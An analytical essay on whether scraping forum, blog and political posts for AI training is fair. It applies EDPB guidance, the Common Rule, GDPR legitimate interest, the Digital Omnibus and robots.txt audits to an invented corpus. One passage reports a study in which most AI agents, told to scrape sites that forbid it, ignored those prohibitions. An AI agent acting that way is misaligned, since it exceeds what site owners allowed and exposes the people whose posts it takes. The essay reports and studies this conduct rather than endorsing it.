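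The answers were collected in 2025 through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a survey exchange site, so people with strong feelings about AI may be over-represented. Most respondents were European. The question asked about "copyright holders", and although forum members normally own the copyright in their posts, respondents may have pictured novelists and illustrators instead. The 31% of practitioners is about 24 of 76 people. Still, a better sample would probably narrow the margin of 90% to 4% but not reverse it.

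### Expecting a use and wanting it

The surveys measure whether people knew about or expected a use of their posts and whether they approved of it, and people can easily do one without the other. In the noyb poll, at least 66% had heard of the training but did not say they wanted it. Most of the Twitter users had not expected researchers to read their tweets, but few minded much.

People who expect their posts to be used in a certain way can protect themselves. Someone who knows that strangers will copy a forum can choose an unrecognisable username, leave out her town or not post. Wanting a use is closer to consent than expecting it. People expect junk mail without agreeing to receive it, and a company that relies on expectation should not present it as agreement.

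noyb runs the two together when it offers the 7% figure as evidence about reasonable expectations. Its better evidence is the 27% who had not heard of the plans, since they could hardly have expected them. But neither this poll nor the Twitter survey asked people what they had expected at the time they posted, which for a corpus reaching back twenty years is the fact a developer most needs.

### The EDPB's factors and examples

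The EDPB includes reasonable expectations among the things a company must consider when it relies on legitimate interest, a legal ground for using personal data without consent. It accepts that people may by now be aware that others collect and reuse what they put online. It does not accept that they can always expect this, for every purpose and every kind of data. In the scraping draft, companies should consider:

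- the nature of the source, such as a social network or a forum;
- how public the material is, and whether the people it concerns published it themselves;
- any restrictions on the site, such as a robots.txt file telling crawlers to keep out;
- the relationship between the person and the company;
- who the person is, for instance a child or a public figure.

The draft applies these factors to two examples. In the first, a person uploads material to an open platform that does not prohibit scraping and tells its users scraping may happen. The EDPB concludes that users can reasonably expect third parties to scrape the material to develop AI. In the second, the platform uses robots.txt and CAPTCHA tests to keep crawlers out and states that it does not allow AI development with its users' data, so users cannot reasonably expect such scraping.

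Real sites often fall between the two examples, and so does the invented forum. It is open to everyone, but for most of its twenty years nobody there had any reason to mention AI training. The examples also tie users' expectations to what the platform says and does, which few users follow closely. The EDPB partly acknowledges this by giving restrictions more weight where people know about them.

The EDPB's research guidelines set a higher standard for data about health, politics and other special categories, which EU law generally forbids anyone to use without a specific exception. One exception covers data that people have "manifestly" made public themselves. The EDPB interprets this to mean that they must have intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to reach the general public.

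In its Example 9, a private psychology institute studies how heavy social media use affects young adults and wants health information from public profiles. The researchers read the platform's privacy policy, test its settings, and find that profiles are public only if users actively choose to make them so. They may therefore use the data. They also pseudonymise it by replacing identifiers with codes, then notify the users through the platform and let them object.

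The method is interesting for AI because the institute examined the platform rather than each user's state of mind. On the invented forum, every post is public and members have no setting to change, so a company using this method could not show the active choice that the EDPB describes. It could argue that anyone who posts on an open forum has plainly chosen to publish, but "manifestly" sets a high threshold, and the EDPB wants users to have known that they were publishing.

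The politician's case is easier to judge, since another of the EDPB's examples allows political scientists to use opinions that politicians have published on social media. Information that the blogger posts about friends or relatives clearly does not count as made public by them. The EDPB adds that publishing one fact about your health does not make your other health information public.

### Whether publicity makes scraping expected

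If privacy depends on what people expect, a company might reduce people's privacy by announcing its plans. Critics have long called expectation tests circular for this reason, and a German court came close to demonstrating the problem.

In May 2025 a consumer advice centre asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta's AI training. The court refused after what heise online's *Urgent decision* describes as a preliminary and summary examination. BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR* reports that Meta had announced on 10 June 2024 that it would start using the data on 26 June. The court held that users could reasonably expect training from the announcement onwards, but it could not establish such an expectation for older posts. On this reasoning, Meta's own announcement created the expectation that counted in its favour.

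The court still found that Meta's interest prevailed despite the older posts, and it gave weight to other protections. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, lists the removal of direct identifiers such as names and telephone numbers, an effective chance to object before training began, and the restriction to public data. The court therefore allowed the training even where users had not expected it, and expectation may not have been the reason it was allowed.

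The EDPB and Nissenbaum each offer a partial answer to the circularity. The EDPB says that a company does not create a reasonable expectation merely by meeting its legal duties to inform people, though the information can count as one element. This answer is limited because the EDPB's own example of permitted scraping depends partly on the platform having told its users. Nissenbaum argues that a practice can be common and well known without being a legitimate norm, so knowing about scraping would not settle whether it serves the interests of a health forum's members or the forum's purposes. Expectations then matter much less, and the argument moves to interests and purposes, on which people disagree. Nissenbaum also concedes a point to critical theorists, who may say that established norms are simply those that suit the powerful.

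The dates of the posts in a training corpus limit the problem, because an announcement in 2024 cannot have affected what someone expected, or chose to post, in 2008. The reach of an announcement limits it too. Meta could at least notify its own users, and fewer than half remembered the notice. A company that scrapes 5 million sites usually has no relationship with the people who posted there and would be relying on general news to inform them.

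Neither limit helps with future posts. As more people learn about scraping, fewer can reasonably expect that nobody is recording, so less of what they write will count as private under the Common Rule's definition, even if they write the same things. Lasting protection needs a test based on more than what people expect.

### Rating sources instead of posts

A company cannot ask 10,000 forum members what they expected, let alone everyone who wrote a billion pages, so it has to judge what groups of people expected. There is some precedent in research. Hutton and Henderson, in *I Didn't Sign Up for This!*, applied contextual integrity to consent in social network studies, to see whether common norms about willingness to share could spare participants constant requests for consent.

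The danger is that group judgments become blanket rules. Zimmer (2018), writing for PERVADE, a project on the ethics of research with data about people's daily lives, argues that a ban on ever quoting tweets would protect some users while ignoring the care others put into speaking publicly. A workable procedure therefore needs several ratings and some way of hearing from the authors. It could run as follows:

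1. Sort the sites into kinds, such as politicians' sites, open health forums and family blogs, using software and human checks.
2. For each kind, fill in the five parameters for an ordinary reader and again for training, and add the intended use.
3. Record whether people published the information about themselves or someone else did.
4. Note the age of the material, what the site told its users at the time, and any restriction on access.
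5. Show a draft rating to people who can speak for the authors.
6. Decide whether to take the source, take it on conditions or leave it out. In doubtful cases, go by the authors with most to lose.

Step 5 draws on the EDPB's research guidelines, which suggest finding out what people expect by consulting organisations that represent them. For the health forum, that could be a patients' association or the forum's moderators. The scraping draft supports leaving out whole sources. Its possible safeguards include excluding sites on especially sensitive subjects, sites that require a login, and directories where people may not realise that anyone can look them up.

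The three sources in the invented corpus come out differently:

| | Health forum | Politician's site | Personal blog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom is it about? | Mostly the authors | The politician | The blogger and named relatives |
| Who published it? | The authors, perhaps under usernames | The politician | The blogger, for everyone |
| Whom was it for? | People with the same condition | Voters and journalists | Friends and passing readers |
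| Could they have expected AI training? | Not for most of the twenty years | Wide reuse, yes | The blogger, for recent posts; the relatives had no say |
| Rating | Leave out unless members' representatives agree | Take | Take on conditions |

The politician's site is easy to judge as long as it contains only what the politician published. If constituents describe their housing or health problems in a comments section, the company should rate that section as a forum.

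The company loses little by leaving out the health forum, because the forum is such a small part of the invented corpus. Leaving out every forum like it would be a bigger loss, because the model would then learn about illness mainly from clinics and journals and miss what patients tell one another about living with it. Some members would probably be glad for their experience to reach more people, which is the reason to ask their representatives before ruling the forum out. Representatives can't consent on behalf of each member, but they are likely to know what would upset people, such as including a thread on bereavement.

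Rating by source works worst for the blog, because the same pages involve both the blogger and the relatives, who have opposite claims. The company could include the blog if it drops pages about named family members. If it cannot find those pages reliably, it should leave the blog out, because the relatives have the most to lose and never published anything.

The work looks manageable. Suppose the company sorts its 5 million sites into 200 kinds and people read 100 sample pages of each, at three minutes a page (these figures are also invented). That would take 1,000 hours, or about half a working year, compared with 42 working years to spend one minute on every site. The main weakness is sorting errors. If the software put 2% of sites in the wrong kind, 100,000 sites would get the wrong rating, including some health forums filed under hobbies. The company can reduce the harm by setting the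 software to put doubtful sites in the sensitive kinds, though it will lose some harmless pages.

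## Choosing between consent, notice and a right to object

Once the company has rated its sources, it has to decide how to treat the people whose words are in them. It can ask them first, tell them and let them object, or take the pages without contacting anyone and rely on other protections. Researchers ask by default and have to justify anything less, while AI developers mostly default to the third option.

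### What informed consent requires

The Common Rule sets out its consent requirements in section 46.116, which anyone can read in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. Researchers must obtain consent before they involve anyone, use language the person understands, and allow time to think and a chance to discuss the study. The request opens with a short account of the main reasons for and against taking part, and it may not ask people to give up legal rights. It normally covers:

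- what the research is for, how long the person's part lasts and what it involves;
- foreseeable risks, and benefits to the person or to others;
- any alternative treatment, which matters mainly in medicine;
- how far the researchers will keep identifying records confidential;
- whom to contact with questions and, in riskier studies, any compensation for injury;
- that taking part is voluntary and that the person may stop at any time without penalty;
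- whether researchers might later remove identifiers and reuse the information without asking again.

Clicking "I agree" on a website's terms of service falls a long way short of this.

If the company wrote such a letter to a member of the invented health forum, it could describe the crawl and the filtering but could say little about the purpose, because customers will decide what a general-purpose model does. It could not honestly promise that she could withdraw at any time, because developers cannot easily remove a post from a trained model. Only the item about later reuse would be simple to write, because her posts would be reused.

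### Testing the corpus against the waiver conditions

A review board can waive consent. Under US law the corpus would seldom get that far, because of the exemption for publicly available information. But the conditions for a waiver are a good test of when it is fair to use people's information without asking, so imagine that the exemption did not exist and that a university team had brought the invented corpus to its board. The board would have to find, and record, that all five of these hold:

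1. The research poses no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. The team could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If it uses identifiable information, the team could not practicably carry it out with information in any other form.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive further relevant information afterwards.

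Whether the risk is minimal depends on the team and its model. The rule compares the likelihood and severity of harm with those of ordinary life. The politician faces hardly any added risk. For a forum member the harm could be severe, such as an employer learning of a diagnosis, but a model trained on a billion pages is unlikely to reproduce her particular post. The chance rises if other people have copied the post around the web, if the team publishes the corpus, or if someone steals the raw crawl. The expected number of people harmed also grows with the size of the corpus. If one page in a million exposed someone (an invented rate), a billion pages would produce about 1,000 cases. A board might therefore approve the project if it considered each person's risk, but not if it counted likely victims.

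The corpus as a whole easily meets the second condition, since nobody could find and ask everyone who wrote its billion pages. The forum's moderators, however, could send a request to everyone who still logs in, though not to members who left years ago or have died. The team would therefore never get consent for all 200,000 posts, but it can do without such a small part of the corpus. A developer could fairly reply that the same is true of every site in turn, until nothing is left. A board therefore needs a separate reason to single out a source, which in this case is that the posts are about illness.

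The corpus as first crawled fails the third condition. Training a language model rarely requires knowing who wrote the text, so the team could remove usernames, signature lines and contact details first. Public figures are the exception, because a model that could not connect the politician with her office would be less useful. The blogger's relatives are not public figures, and no general-purpose model needs their names. Nobody can find every identifier in a billion pages, but a sensible board would still ask the team to remove those it can find.

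The fourth condition is about what people lose by not being asked. A forum member in the EU has a legal right to object to some uses of her data, but she can't exercise it if she never hears of them. If the forum once promised that posts would stay on the site, its members also lose what they were promised. On these facts the forum probably fails this condition, and so do the pages about the blogger's relatives, who never had a say. The politician loses only what she had already given up.

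Informing people afterwards is the easiest condition to meet, and it depends almost entirely on whether the team is willing. It suits studies that mislead people for good reason, such as a psychology experiment whose subjects learn its real purpose at the end. The team could publish a list of the sites it used and ask the forum's moderators to post a notice. A company that kept its corpus secret would not meet this condition, though it could have done so with very little effort.

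The board should turn down the original corpus because a waiver must meet all five criteria. A version without the forum, the named relatives and the identifiers that software can find would have a reasonable chance of approval. Instead of waiving consent entirely, the board may also approve a consent request that leaves out some of the usual elements. For the forum, that could be a short message from the moderators.

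### Broad and dynamic consent

Like model developers, researchers who collect data for later use cannot yet say what they will do with it. One answer is broad consent, in which a person agrees to future research in a stated area before the particular projects are known. Under the Common Rule, researchers can ask for broad consent to store and reuse identifiable information first collected for another purpose, such as forum posts.

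The request must describe the types of research clearly enough that a reasonable person would expect them. It must state what information is covered, which kinds of institution may receive that information, and how long they may keep it, which can be indefinitely. It must also warn people that they will not be told about particular studies, some of which they might have refused. A board may not drop any of these elements.

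If someone refuses broad consent, no board can later waive consent for storing or reusing that person's information. This protects people who are asked and refuse, but it gives researchers a reason not to ask. A team that wrote to the forum's 10,000 members and received 500 refusals would have to leave those 500 out, while a team that wrote to nobody could apply for a waiver covering all 10,000.

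In its research guidelines the EDPB requires the area to have real limits. Cancer research or criminology would do, but "scientific research" on its own would not. Researchers then have to make up for what they could not say at the start:

- They publish details of each project as it begins, so that people can withdraw if they dislike it, and offer updates, for instance through a newsletter.
- Before each project they check that it stays within what people agreed to and would reasonably expect, if possible by consulting groups that represent them.
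- Where needed they add controls, such as an expiry date on the consent, an independent trustee who manages access, or an oversight body that includes a representative of the participants.

The EDPB's example is a network of university hospitals that wants to reuse treatment records. Patients agree to research across a range of named medical disciplines. An ethics committee approves every project, and the network lists each one on a website. A patient's new treatment records keep entering the pool for five years, after which the hospital has to ask again. The network also asks patients if it adds a discipline.

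Under dynamic consent, researchers ask people for consent again for each new project, or each stage of one, when its purpose becomes clear. It suits long studies in which researchers know their participants. The EDPB expects researchers who hold broad consent to switch to dynamic consent when a project would surprise the people concerned.

A company that scrapes posts can't use dynamic consent, because it has no way to contact the people who wrote them. Broad consent suits it little better, since "training AI models" is probably at least as broad as "scientific research". The forum could use either. It might ask members to consent for five years to the use of their posts in training models that answer questions about their condition, put two members on a panel that approves each developer, and list the approved developers on a public page. This would cover future posts and existing members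 who still log in.

Even valid consent may not be enough for a European research team. The EDPB distinguishes consent to take part in research, which is an ethical requirement, from consent as a legal ground for using personal data. A team can request both on one form if it keeps the requests clearly separate.

### Legitimate interest under the GDPR

In its draft on scraping, the EDPB concludes that consent "would most probably not be an applicable legal basis", because a scraper has no direct relationship with the people concerned and probably can't identify them all. It also says a company may not claim to have consent just because someone put information on an open web page, since that is not agreement to scraping for a specific purpose, or because a website didn't block crawlers.

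Private developers therefore usually rely on legitimate interest, which has three conditions. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Building a chatbot to help users or detecting fraud can qualify. A company that has not yet decided what its model is for should at least state that it aims to develop the model and whether that aim is commercial.

Using the personal data must also be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work equally well. A company that scrapes whatever it finds will struggle to meet this test if a narrower crawl, pseudonymised text or synthetic data would have worked. The test is close to the Common Rule's question about identifiable information, and the invented corpus has the same difficulty meeting it.

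The last condition is a balancing test, which weighs the company's interest against people's interests, rights and reasonable expectations. The balance shifts against the company as the data gets more sensitive and as the crawl covers more people and more years. Safeguards help the company only if they go beyond what the law already requires, so publishing a privacy notice that the GDPR requires does not count.

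In one EDPB example, an organisation that collects online voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator, without additional safeguards, can't rely on legitimate interest. In another, a text developer generally can if it uses only freely accessible material that people have manifestly made public themselves, leaves out protected copyright works, limits memorisation and harmful output, names its sources and helps people exercise their rights. The invented company could handle the politician's site that way but not the blog, because the relatives did not publish anything.

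For the health forum, the balancing test is not enough, because the law also bans using special category data without a specific exception. In *GC and Others* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that this ban binds a search engine within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB thinks this reasoning can extend to special category data that a scraper picks up incidentally, if the scraper could not reasonably have known in advance that it would collect such data and takes measures before, during and after training to remove it and keep it out of the model's output.

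That would help the company with a remark about somebody's diabetes on a cooking site, but not with a forum devoted to illness, because the company could see the forum's subject from its front page. Unless another exception applies, the company has to leave the forum out or obtain explicit consent, much as the waiver conditions suggested.

In its research guidelines, the EDPB accepts that a controller can often give "significant weight" to genuine scientific research, including commercial research, when balancing interests, because research benefits society. A researcher may also be able to refuse an objection when the work is necessary for a task in the public interest. The researcher must still adopt safeguards suited to the project and weigh any remaining risk. The invented company meets few of the six factors that mark genuine research, so it would have to justify its processing without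 these allowances.

### When a public notice is enough

A company that relies on legitimate interest still has to tell people what it is doing. The GDPR excuses it from telling them individually if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB does not want companies outside research, archiving and statistics to rely on this exception routinely. They should judge the dataset as a whole, considering how many people it covers, how old it is and what safeguards they have adopted.

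Two examples in the scraping draft come out in opposite ways. The table sets them beside the invented forum.

| | Old forum and social media pages | Closed discussion group | Invented health forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Thousands or millions | 5,000 | 10,000 accounts |
| Age of the posts | Up to 20 years | Two years | Up to 20 years |
| Identifiers | No direct ones | Full names, email addresses and participant IDs | Usernames, sometimes more in signature lines |
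| Can the developer reach people? | No direct link | Yes, by email | Not directly, but the moderators can |
| Notice | Public notice on the developer's website | Individual notice | Public notice, on a strict reading |

The developer also leaves out old web pages that directly identify people. A public notice must give the purposes, legal ground, kinds of data, people's rights and the sources, as precisely as possible. The EDPB recommends a searchable list of domains and page addresses with collection dates.

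The examples differ mainly in whether the developer already holds an address. That is reasonable, because the GDPR does not make a company collect more data just to contact people. But the forum's members get only a notice on a website they have no reason to visit, from a company they may never have heard of. Several developers might scrape the forum, each with its own notice. One message through the moderators would reach far more members, and nothing in the EDPB's reasoning prevents a company from sending it. If the company did this only for sites in its most sensitive categories, say 10,000 of the 5 million (an invented figure), the work would be modest and software could do most of it.

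Notice is most useful if people can act on it in time. The extra safeguards that the EDPB counts in the balancing test include a right to object before collection begins and an opt-out list, on which people name the sites where they have posted and supply details that identify them there. The opt-out list is awkward for the forum, because a member who has kept her real name off it for fifteen years would have to tell an AI company which account is hers. The company could reduce the problem by asking only for a username and a site address.

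### Meta's notice and objection form

Meta, which could notify its own account holders, relied on notice with a right to object. It had planned to begin training in June 2024 but paused at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU. In spring 2025 it notified users and gave them a form to object, then began training on their public posts at the end of May.

The Irish regulator did not stop Meta's training. On 21 May 2025 it said that Meta had made changes in response to its recommendations, including clearer notices, a longer notice period and a simpler objection form. It required Meta to report later that year on how well the measures worked. On 23 May the Cologne court refused to stop the training, and the Hamburg regulator then dropped its own urgent procedure.

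These decisions support notice with a right to object, but they concern a company in Meta's position. The Cologne court also relied on other safeguards, and the objection form worked best for people who used Meta's services and saw the notice. A woman without an account whose brother had written publicly about her divorce received no message. Nearly everyone in the invented company's corpus would likewise receive no message.

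### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon write the developers' legal ground into the GDPR. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new Article 88c that would recognise AI development and operation as a possible legitimate interest. The article is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law (the European Parliament's official file is *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, companies would still have to show necessity, pass a balancing test and provide safeguards, including an unconditional right to object.

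The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, changed their position more than once. Their compromise draft of 15 April 2026 rejected the article, and Agence Europe ran the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Tar and Newman (2026) then reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* that a new draft of 21 May had restored the wording.

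Some governments still objected. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia disliked singling out one technology in a law that had avoided doing so. The Council nevertheless agreed its position on 21 October. Under that position, companies could train on personal data without consent or pseudonymisation if they had a legitimate interest, and people could object.

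Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against. Germany was probably not seeking stricter privacy, since it had earlier proposed exempting certain companies, non-profit bodies and individuals from the GDPR altogether.

In noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement published two days after the vote, founder Max Schrems called the result "a digital expropriation of Europeans". noyb interprets the article, now numbered 88bis, as presuming that a company's interest prevails whenever it uses data "in the context of AI". It also says the safeguards only refer to duties companies already have.

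The complaint about safeguards seems right. Losing the unconditional right to object in the Commission's proposal would matter, because the GDPR's existing Article 21 is weaker. Under that article, a person objects on grounds relating to her own situation, and a company can refuse if it shows compelling reasons. noyb's claim that companies would face "virtually no restrictions" goes too far, because a legal ground is only one of the GDPR's requirements. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White describes the Council's text as clarifying the legal ground while keeping the need for appropriate safeguards. White also reports that the Council would allow sensitive data in model training subject to new safeguards, which could eventually change the answer for the health forum.

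The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the final negotiations can't start until then. Its two lead negotiators are working through more than 1,500 amendments and disagree about the basics. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, says she will not compromise on data protection. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants real deregulation and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Until the negotiations finish, the company behind the invented corpus has to work with the three conditions as they stand.

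### The case for scraping without consent

Developers' most practical argument is that asking everyone for consent is impossible. The EDPB largely accepts this, and rightly, since asking could mean a billion requests. But impossibility satisfies only one of the five waiver conditions. A researcher who can't ask still has to keep the risk low, do without identifiers where possible and tell people afterwards. The argument is also weaker for smaller, better organised sources, such as a forum with moderators.

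A second argument is that a corpus built only from volunteers would be skewed. Suppose 3,000 of the forum's 10,000 members still log in, and 40% of those consent (again invented figures). The company would have permission from 1,200 members, who would probably be newer, more active and less embarrassed about their illness than the rest. A model trained on their posts would learn less about the people who found the illness hardest to talk about.

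CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a think tank's analysis of the Omnibus, says developers and the people in the data share an interest in purposes such as reducing bias and representing more languages and cultures. It welcomes a written legal ground because uncertainty has held back European developers. The point about languages is strong, because a language with few web pages could lose most of its presence in an opt-in corpus, while English would be barely affected.

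Critics can answer that the web is already skewed towards people with time, confidence and an internet connection, and that opt-out has its own bias because it removes the best-informed people. Skew is a reason to sample carefully and, if necessary, pay people for text, but it is a weak reason to take posts from people who would have refused.

Developers also argue that a machine may learn from whatever a person may read. The comparison fails for much the same reason as the one with a public park, since no human reader copies 200,000 posts to a server or answers questions from millions of strangers. Anyone can open the forum, learn how people cope with an illness, and write about it without asking, and US research rules come close to supporting the developers' argument through their exemption for public information. But researchers are human readers too, and their profession still expects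 them to take care when they read people's posts systematically and for a purpose.

In *The Great Scrape* (2025), the American privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that data being public does not make it free to scrape. They point out that privacy law regularly protects information that other people can see. They find that scraping conflicts with nearly every main principle of privacy law, including consent, fairness, transparency, purpose limits, data minimisation and security. Even if a company cannot feasibly ask for consent, it must still meet the other principles. Solove and Hartzog do not want a ban, since web search, archives and valuable research depend on scraping. They would judge scraping by whether it serves the public interest.

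The developers' broadest claim is that everyone benefits from better models. Much of this is true, and forum members would gain too if a model explained their treatment more clearly. The objection is that the benefits are spread over everybody while the risks fall on particular people who did not choose them, and most of the profits go to the company. The Belmont principle of fair selection is meant for this situation. It is also hard to see how the benefit depends on any one sensitive source. A developer who thinks it does could name the source and explain why, as a researcher would have to.

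### Applying the choice to the invented corpus

The company would do better to combine methods than to rely on one. For the politician's site, a public notice is enough. For most of the 5 million sites, the company could publish a searchable list of domains, wait two months before training, and let people object by giving just a username or page address. For the blog, it should do the same after removing the pages about named relatives, since a notice is unlikely to reach those relatives.

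For the forum, the company should ask members for consent through the moderators and collect posts only from those who agree. This is slower, and the 1,200 who agree will have quoted other members in their replies, so the company also has to remove quotes from people who did not agree.

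## Following a website's refusal to be scraped

Some site owners refuse AI crawlers before any company has rated their pages or published a notice. They do so in several ways, so a crawler that checks only one will miss many refusals.

### How a site refuses

The oldest method is robots.txt, a plain text file that a website keeps at a fixed address for crawlers to read first. The convention dates from 1995, as Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) recount in *Consent in Crisis*. Site owners used it for practical reasons, such as keeping crawlers from overloading a server or getting lost in an endless online calendar. Suppose the owner of the invented health forum publishes this file:

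```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/
```

Each group of lines starts with the names of the crawlers it applies to. GPTBot belongs to OpenAI, and CCBot belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit whose published copies of the web are a main source of training text. "Disallow: /" bars both from every page. The asterisk stands for any crawler the file does not name, and those crawlers are barred only from the member profiles.

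The invented company's crawler, which the owner has never heard of, could therefore copy every thread and still obey robots.txt. The owner could use the asterisk to block all crawlers from the site, but that would also shut out search engines and make it hard for newly diagnosed people to find the forum. A company acting in good faith would treat a ban on any AI crawler as a ban on its own crawler.

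Newer signals let website owners refuse a particular use of their content instead of a particular crawler. In 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, introduced a robots.txt line that owners can use to allow search but refuse AI training. Some owners add an ai.txt file, which often states their wishes in ordinary sentences, but neither file can block a crawler.

Terms of service are a contract, and they can prohibit any use the website chooses. Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026), in *SCRAPEBENCH*, examined 1,895 of the world's most visited websites, excluding those whose rules were conditional, and found that 1,626 prohibited scraping. Of these, 1,024 did so only in their terms and 101 only in robots.txt. A crawler that checked only robots.txt would miss 63% of the 1,626 refusals.

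Developers used to have a fair excuse for not following sites' terms, because nobody could read the terms of millions of sites. That excuse is weak now that language models can read them. Imperial and colleagues had a language model label the terms and checked 15% of the sites by hand, and the two agreed on 97.9% of the terms. But when the researchers told six AI agents to scrape the sites that prohibited it, five almost never held back. Three of the six held back more than 70% of the time once the prompt included the text of the rules, so a company that collects data with agents would have to supply the rules itself, and even that would not guarantee that the agents obey them.

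A login wall blocks crawlers by showing pages only to people with an account, and a CAPTCHA blocks them by setting a task meant to be easy for a person and hard for a program. Getting past either takes a deliberate step, such as opening an account for the crawler, so a company that does so can hardly claim it overlooked the refusal. But the reason for the barrier may be unclear, since owners also use CAPTCHAs to prevent spam and overload.

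Whether a robots.txt file is legally binding depends on the place and the purpose. EU copyright law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rightholder has refused in a suitable way, such as by machine-readable means. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) describes two rulings from 2024 that show how unsettled this is. A Budapest appeal court accepted robots.txt as a valid objection in a case about a search engine, while an Amsterdam court found that a file naming only certain AI crawlers was insufficient.

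### Whose refusal it is

All of these signals come from whoever runs the site. A post on the forum also concerns its author and anyone the author describes, and they may disagree with the owner or with each other. A member with a rare illness might be glad for a model to learn from her account even though the owner has banned AI crawlers. Another member might hate the idea on a forum whose owner has never thought about it. On the personal blog, the blogger controls the file, but the sister whose divorce appears there has no control over it.

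Website owners may also refuse scraping to protect their own interests. In 2010 PatientsLikeMe, a health support site, traced a data-mining bot to a marketing firm and sent a legal demand to stop. Its members were alarmed to realise the company was defending its ownership of their posts, not their privacy. PatientsLikeMe itself sold data to researchers, as its terms allowed, but many members had not understood this. The case appears in Fiesler, Beard and Keegan (2020), *No Robots, Spiders, or Scrapers*, a study of what social media sites' terms forbid.

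That study began with Wikipedia's list of 165 social networking sites, which leaves out Reddit. The researchers kept the 116 that were still running, had terms of service and had appeared in published research, and read the terms as they stood in November 2017. The average document ran to 5,520 words. Ninety-one of the sites had a rule about collecting data, and many had more than one:

- 63 banned automated collection;
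- 47 banned collecting data without saying how;
- 24 required permission, from the site or sometimes from its users;
- 14 banned copying by hand.

The rules took little account of context. Only four sites substantively mentioned the purpose of collection, and none made an exception for academic research. FetLife, a social network for people interested in kink, was unusually clear in banning academic and corporate research without its written consent. On other sites, a researcher could not tell whether the owner objected to scientific research, competitors or server load.

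### Site terms and moderators in research

Researchers disagree about whether breaking a site's terms is unethical. Many thought the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional body for computing, forbade it, but a 2018 revision removed the sentence they relied on. Fiesler and colleagues argue that the terms should not decide the matter either way. Researchers may have good reason to break a ban that stops outsiders from testing a platform for discrimination. Even a site with no ban may contain a lot of material that its users would hate to see collected.

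They also doubt that terms reveal what users expect, since few people read them. They suggest asking a community's moderators or members. A researcher who wants to study the health forum would write to the moderators, explain the project, and change or drop it if they object. Moderators can explain preferences that a robots.txt file can't express, such as welcoming a study of treatment side effects but not one of grief. They are often volunteers, though, with no say over that file.

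AI developers can also consult moderators, but they would find it much harder to use the researchers' argument for sometimes breaking a site's terms. That argument depends on a specific public benefit that nobody could get with permission, such as exposing discrimination by the platform that wrote the terms. A company that wants to add one more forum to a general-purpose model's training data has no comparable reason.

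### How often sites refuse

Longpre and colleagues carried out the first large audit of websites' refusals to be scraped. They studied about 14,000 domains behind three widely used text corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Some were the largest sources in each corpus, and 10,000 were a random sample of domains that appeared in all three. The researchers used Internet Archive copies of each site to track its robots.txt and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024.

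Text counted as restricted if its site completely shut out the crawler of at least one of several AI developers or archives. About 1% of the text in the three corpora was restricted in mid-2023, and 5% to 7% in April 2024. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Terms of service were stricter. About 45% of C4 came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use.

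The bans were uneven, as one would expect from the example file above. Of the text from C4's largest sources, 25.9% came from sites that blocked OpenAI's crawlers, 13.3% from sites that blocked Anthropic's and 4.1% from sites that blocked Meta's. Site owners had probably heard of ChatGPT and copied a line that blocked its maker, since it seems unlikely that so many trusted Meta more.

The numbers are more than two years old, but the study still shows how quickly website owners reacted once they learned about AI training.

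Images raise a further difficulty because the server that stores an image may not belong to the site that displays it. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool, the DataComp project's collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. The dataset contains captions and links, so users download the images from their original addresses. The researchers took samples of 12.8 million and 128 million pairs, kept those with English captions, and read the terms of the 50 domains that supplied the most images.

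About 60% of the images from those 50 domains came from domains whose terms prohibited scraping. The 50 domains supplied only about 45% of the English images that could still be downloaded, so the figure does not describe the whole dataset. The figure may also leave out some refusals. Many of the links lead to storage services such as Amazon's, and the dataset does not record the page where each picture appeared, so nobody can look up the terms that the page's owner chose.

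Lee and colleagues also found that the usual download tool does not identify itself as an AI crawler. Banning GPTBot by name therefore does not stop developers from fetching a site's pictures through CommonPool's links. Among images from sites whose robots.txt mentioned GPTBot, 93% came from sites that banned it entirely.

### Refusals set by platforms

In an audit published in November 2026, Lawenda examined who wrote the refusals. In October he crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists derived mainly from Common Crawl, and reached 3,445,751 sites. The share refusing AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These shares are lower than those Longpre and colleagues found, partly because Lawenda counted sites rather than text, and small sites rarely refuse. Sites on a popularity ranking refused 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest.

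He compared each file with the templates that website platforms and hosting companies generate for their customers. Default settings accounted for 15% to 78% of the refusals, depending on the country. The share was highest in the Czech Republic, where the online shop platform Shoptet refuses AI training by default. Archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops show that the refusal appeared on 23 of them between August and September 2026, so one company's decision seems to have added it to thousands of shops within weeks.

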